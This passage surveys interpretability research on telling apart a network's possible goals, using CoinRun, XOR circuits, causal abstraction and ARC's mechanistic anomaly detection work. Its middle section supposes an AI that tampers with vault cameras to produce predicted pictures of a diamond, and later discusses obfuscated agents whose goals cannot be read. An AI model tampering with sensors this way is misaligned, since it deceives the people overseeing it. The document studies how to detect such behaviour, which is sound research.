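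In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation of the kind interpretability researchers look for. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which steps the network performs and which neurons perform them.

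The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that were always right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped in activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

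As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different interpretation.

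These numbers are less alarming for the CoinRun question than they look. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and all 85 circuits get them right. The explanations differ on how the network works but not on what it will do. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

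It would matter more if two explanations agreed on the training data but not elsewhere. This can happen in the two-number network from earlier if its readout is (1/2, 1/6) and any output above 0.4 counts as a "yes". One circuit keeps only the first number, which stands for the coin, and another keeps only the second, which stands for the level end.

| | Neither, (0, 0) | Both, (1, 3) | Coin alone, (1, 0) | Level end alone, (0, 3) |
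|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Coin circuit | no | yes | yes | no |
| Level-end circuit | no | yes | no | yes |

Both circuits reproduce the network's answers on all the training data, so a researcher could report either one, but the two lead to opposite predictions about a moved coin. Both predictions would be partly wrong, because the whole network outputs yes when either feature is present. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. That would help here, since each circuit omits a number that contributes half of the network's output.

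### Matching a network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the search for a matching algorithm can succeed too easily. On a popular view called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate values. Researchers need a map between the activations and those values. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in the dispute over misleading edits, uses a linear map, but Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible function.

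They prove that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as images made of pixels with a fixed number of values are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
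- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each layer still contains enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do and find activations that produce the same result. Because the map does this computation, the match reveals little about the network. If a CoinRun agent met these assumptions on ordinary levels, it would match both "go to the coin" and "go to the level end".

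Flexible maps also succeeded in practice. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm for supplying the missing name in a sentence and used flexible maps to match it perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. But a map failed when they tested it on names it had not been trained on. Linear maps were more informative, because their success roughly followed the model's own progress during training. The researchers find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

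Restricting the map still wouldn't distinguish the coin from the level end. On ordinary levels, DAS would return the same map for an algorithm with the intermediate value "near the coin" as for one with "near the level end", just as a training procedure returns the same probe for both labels.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several for the same task and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a copying task. Each model saw a sequence of unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to supply the sixth. The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

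In the largest model, two circuits from words of similar frequency shared, on average, only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from words of different frequencies shared 36.6%. But the connections that seemed specific to one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

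Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method returns one of many interchangeable circuits for the same mechanism. As a check, they trained small networks to use different rules after different cues, and their tests detected the difference. They did not look for differences between features inside a component, such as an attention head, where a network might well distinguish a coin from a wall.

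Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of the extraction method and reached a less reassuring conclusion. On the missing-name task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 combinations of settings produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. About 48% of the circuits attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. The examples on which the circuits succeeded overlapped barely more than expected by chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.015.

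Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, which is fair, but it doesn't show that the model has thousands of mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, so many were poor descriptions of the model. The largest circuits agreed on 92% of examples, although their few mistakes still tended to be on different examples.

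The answer also depends on the task and the level of detail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task can work poorly on another, which suggests that models sometimes use different mechanisms for different variants. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole components were consistent for a given task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits built from neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

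Separate groups of neurons can sometimes produce the same change. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first-step question often made the model prefer "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. A researcher who stops a CoinRun agent by editing a few "coin" neurons therefore can't assume that no other neurons could have stopped it.

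### A test that cannot tell 561 from a prime

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center has a different worry. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he asks whether a system could give the same output for two very different reasons, with no practical way to tell which one applies to a given input.

His closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test uses a number a smaller than the number n being tested, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes always pass and most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

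The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence involving its factors:

1. Let p be one of the three factors. If p divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, so both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by p.
2. If p does not divide a, Fermat's little theorem says that a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.
3. For the three factors, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560, since 560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a.
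4. In both cases, p divides a⁵⁶¹ − a. Since this is true of 3, 11 and 17, their product 561 divides it too, and the test passes.

The prime 563 passes the test for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. The test runs the same procedure on 561 and 563 without factoring either number. Someone who inspected its intermediate steps might find nothing that represented "prime" or "not prime".

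Christiano compares this to tampering with sensors. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI that predicts what the cameras will show. The AI may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will interfere with the cameras. If these cases are like 563 and 561, the AI's internals might not reveal which case it is predicting. An AI that searched for actions predicted to produce good pictures could then choose tampering, much as a search for large "primes" with some unusual property could return Carmichael numbers.

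Interpretability wouldn't solve this problem. If no efficient procedure can separate the two cases, understanding the network won't supply one.

Christiano hoped to prove that sufficiently different mechanisms can always be told apart. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no clear counterexample, and even the Fermat test isn't one, because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that when n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers from 1 to n − 1 whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and the square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 fails the test.

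This is only partly reassuring. Christiano points out that mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a better one, and that nobody knows an automatic way to turn it into a better one. Gradient descent might likewise find a good predictor without finding anything that distinguishes between the reasons for its predictions.

CoinRun is much easier than this, because it is easy to write a program that detects the coin and the wall separately. ARC's problem is slightly different, because it concerns one network that gives the same output for different reasons on different inputs. A solution to ARC's problem might flag a level where the coin has moved as abnormal when the agent reaches that level, without predicting where the agent will go.

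### ARC's later work

ARC has not settled the question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, says nobody has turned the hope of detecting outputs produced "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. That work is mostly on hold. Outside ARC, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried to detect unusual internal activity and succeeded on some tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that such methods may be useful when little is at stake but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake.

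*Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs from its internals better than running it on random inputs would. ARC has a method that does this for a simple kind of network, but the guarantee holds on average over randomly chosen weights, and a trained agent's weights are far from random. The method also needs a description of the inputs, so a researcher applying something like it to CoinRun would have to describe levels with a moved coin, though they wouldn't have to build any.

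The overview raises another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more, in any reasonable time, than running it. Suppose someone scrambled two CoinRun agents this way, one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the level end. Reading their weights would then reveal no more than running them, and on ordinary levels they behave the same. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles a network. To address the obstacle, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

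### What should a feature be called?

Even with a single, complete circuit, researchers would still have to say what its parts stand for. If they name a feature after the ordinary frames that activate it most, "coin" and "object at the end of the level" may fit it equally well.

A feature's effect on the output can also lead researchers to give it the wrong name. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a language model answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything about the particular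 question. Calling them "capital city" neurons would suggest, without evidence, that they carried the answer.

That check works because the questions have different answers. It wouldn't distinguish "coin" from "level end", because the two change together on ordinary levels.

A better reply is that researchers can also examine what causes a feature to become active. Suppose an earlier layer computes c, which is 1 when there is a coin on the screen, and e, which is 1 when there is an end wall. A later feature might be either

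- f = c, or
- g = max(0, c + e − 1).

f and g are equal on frames that show both objects or neither. But f has no connection from e, so a researcher can tell from the weights that f would respond to a coin in the middle of a level and g would not.

c and e need names too. The researcher can trace them back through earlier layers to the pixels, whose positions and colours are known, and may find that c responds to any yellow disc. This doesn't separate "coin" from "yellow disc", but it rules out "object at the end of the level", which is enough to predict that the feature will respond to a moved coin. The same approach might also help with the yellow gem, because the weights could show which of the three colour grids a detector uses.

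In practice, tracing is difficult because each feature may depend on thousands of weights. Researchers usually simplify the network first, and the simplified version may produce the same outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that sparse replacements for parts of a model can have this problem, and points out that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Tracing is also less helpful for abstract features, such as "true" and "true according to smart humans", because a language model would compute both from the same words.

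A feature's effects later in the network narrow the options less in CoinRun, because either goal makes the agent move right. The two goals would differ most clearly in how the agent responds to a coin it has already passed. The image is centred on the character, so this coin would appear on the left, where ordinary levels almost never show one. If the later layers have separate weights for each position, training on ordinary levels would have done little to adjust the weights that connect a coin on the left to moving left, and some may still be close to their random starting values. A researcher could perhaps predict the agent's behaviour from those weights, but that behaviour might result from the random seed rather than a preference for coins.

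### No answer, or an answer that is hard to find?

These arguments can support either the claim that nothing in the network determines which goal the agent has, or the claim that something does but researchers can't find it.

The weights determine how the agent behaves on moved-coin levels, so the first claim is false if it means that this behaviour is undetermined. The XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations, but each input produced only one output. Choosing a different map or a different name for a feature doesn't change what the network will do.

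The claim is more plausible if it concerns how to describe the agent. Asking whether the agent pursues the coin or the level end assumes that one of these descriptions is right. The network in the table above responds to both, and the CoinRun agent that ran through the end wall pursued neither exactly. There may also be several equally good accounts of how an agent plays ordinary levels, and the results of Méloux and colleagues are most relevant here. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking what the agent will do on a particular kind of level, but they have to think of that kind of level first.

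The second claim is more serious for anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour. Christiano separates the two issues similarly in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC plans to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, then use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere. This assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds.
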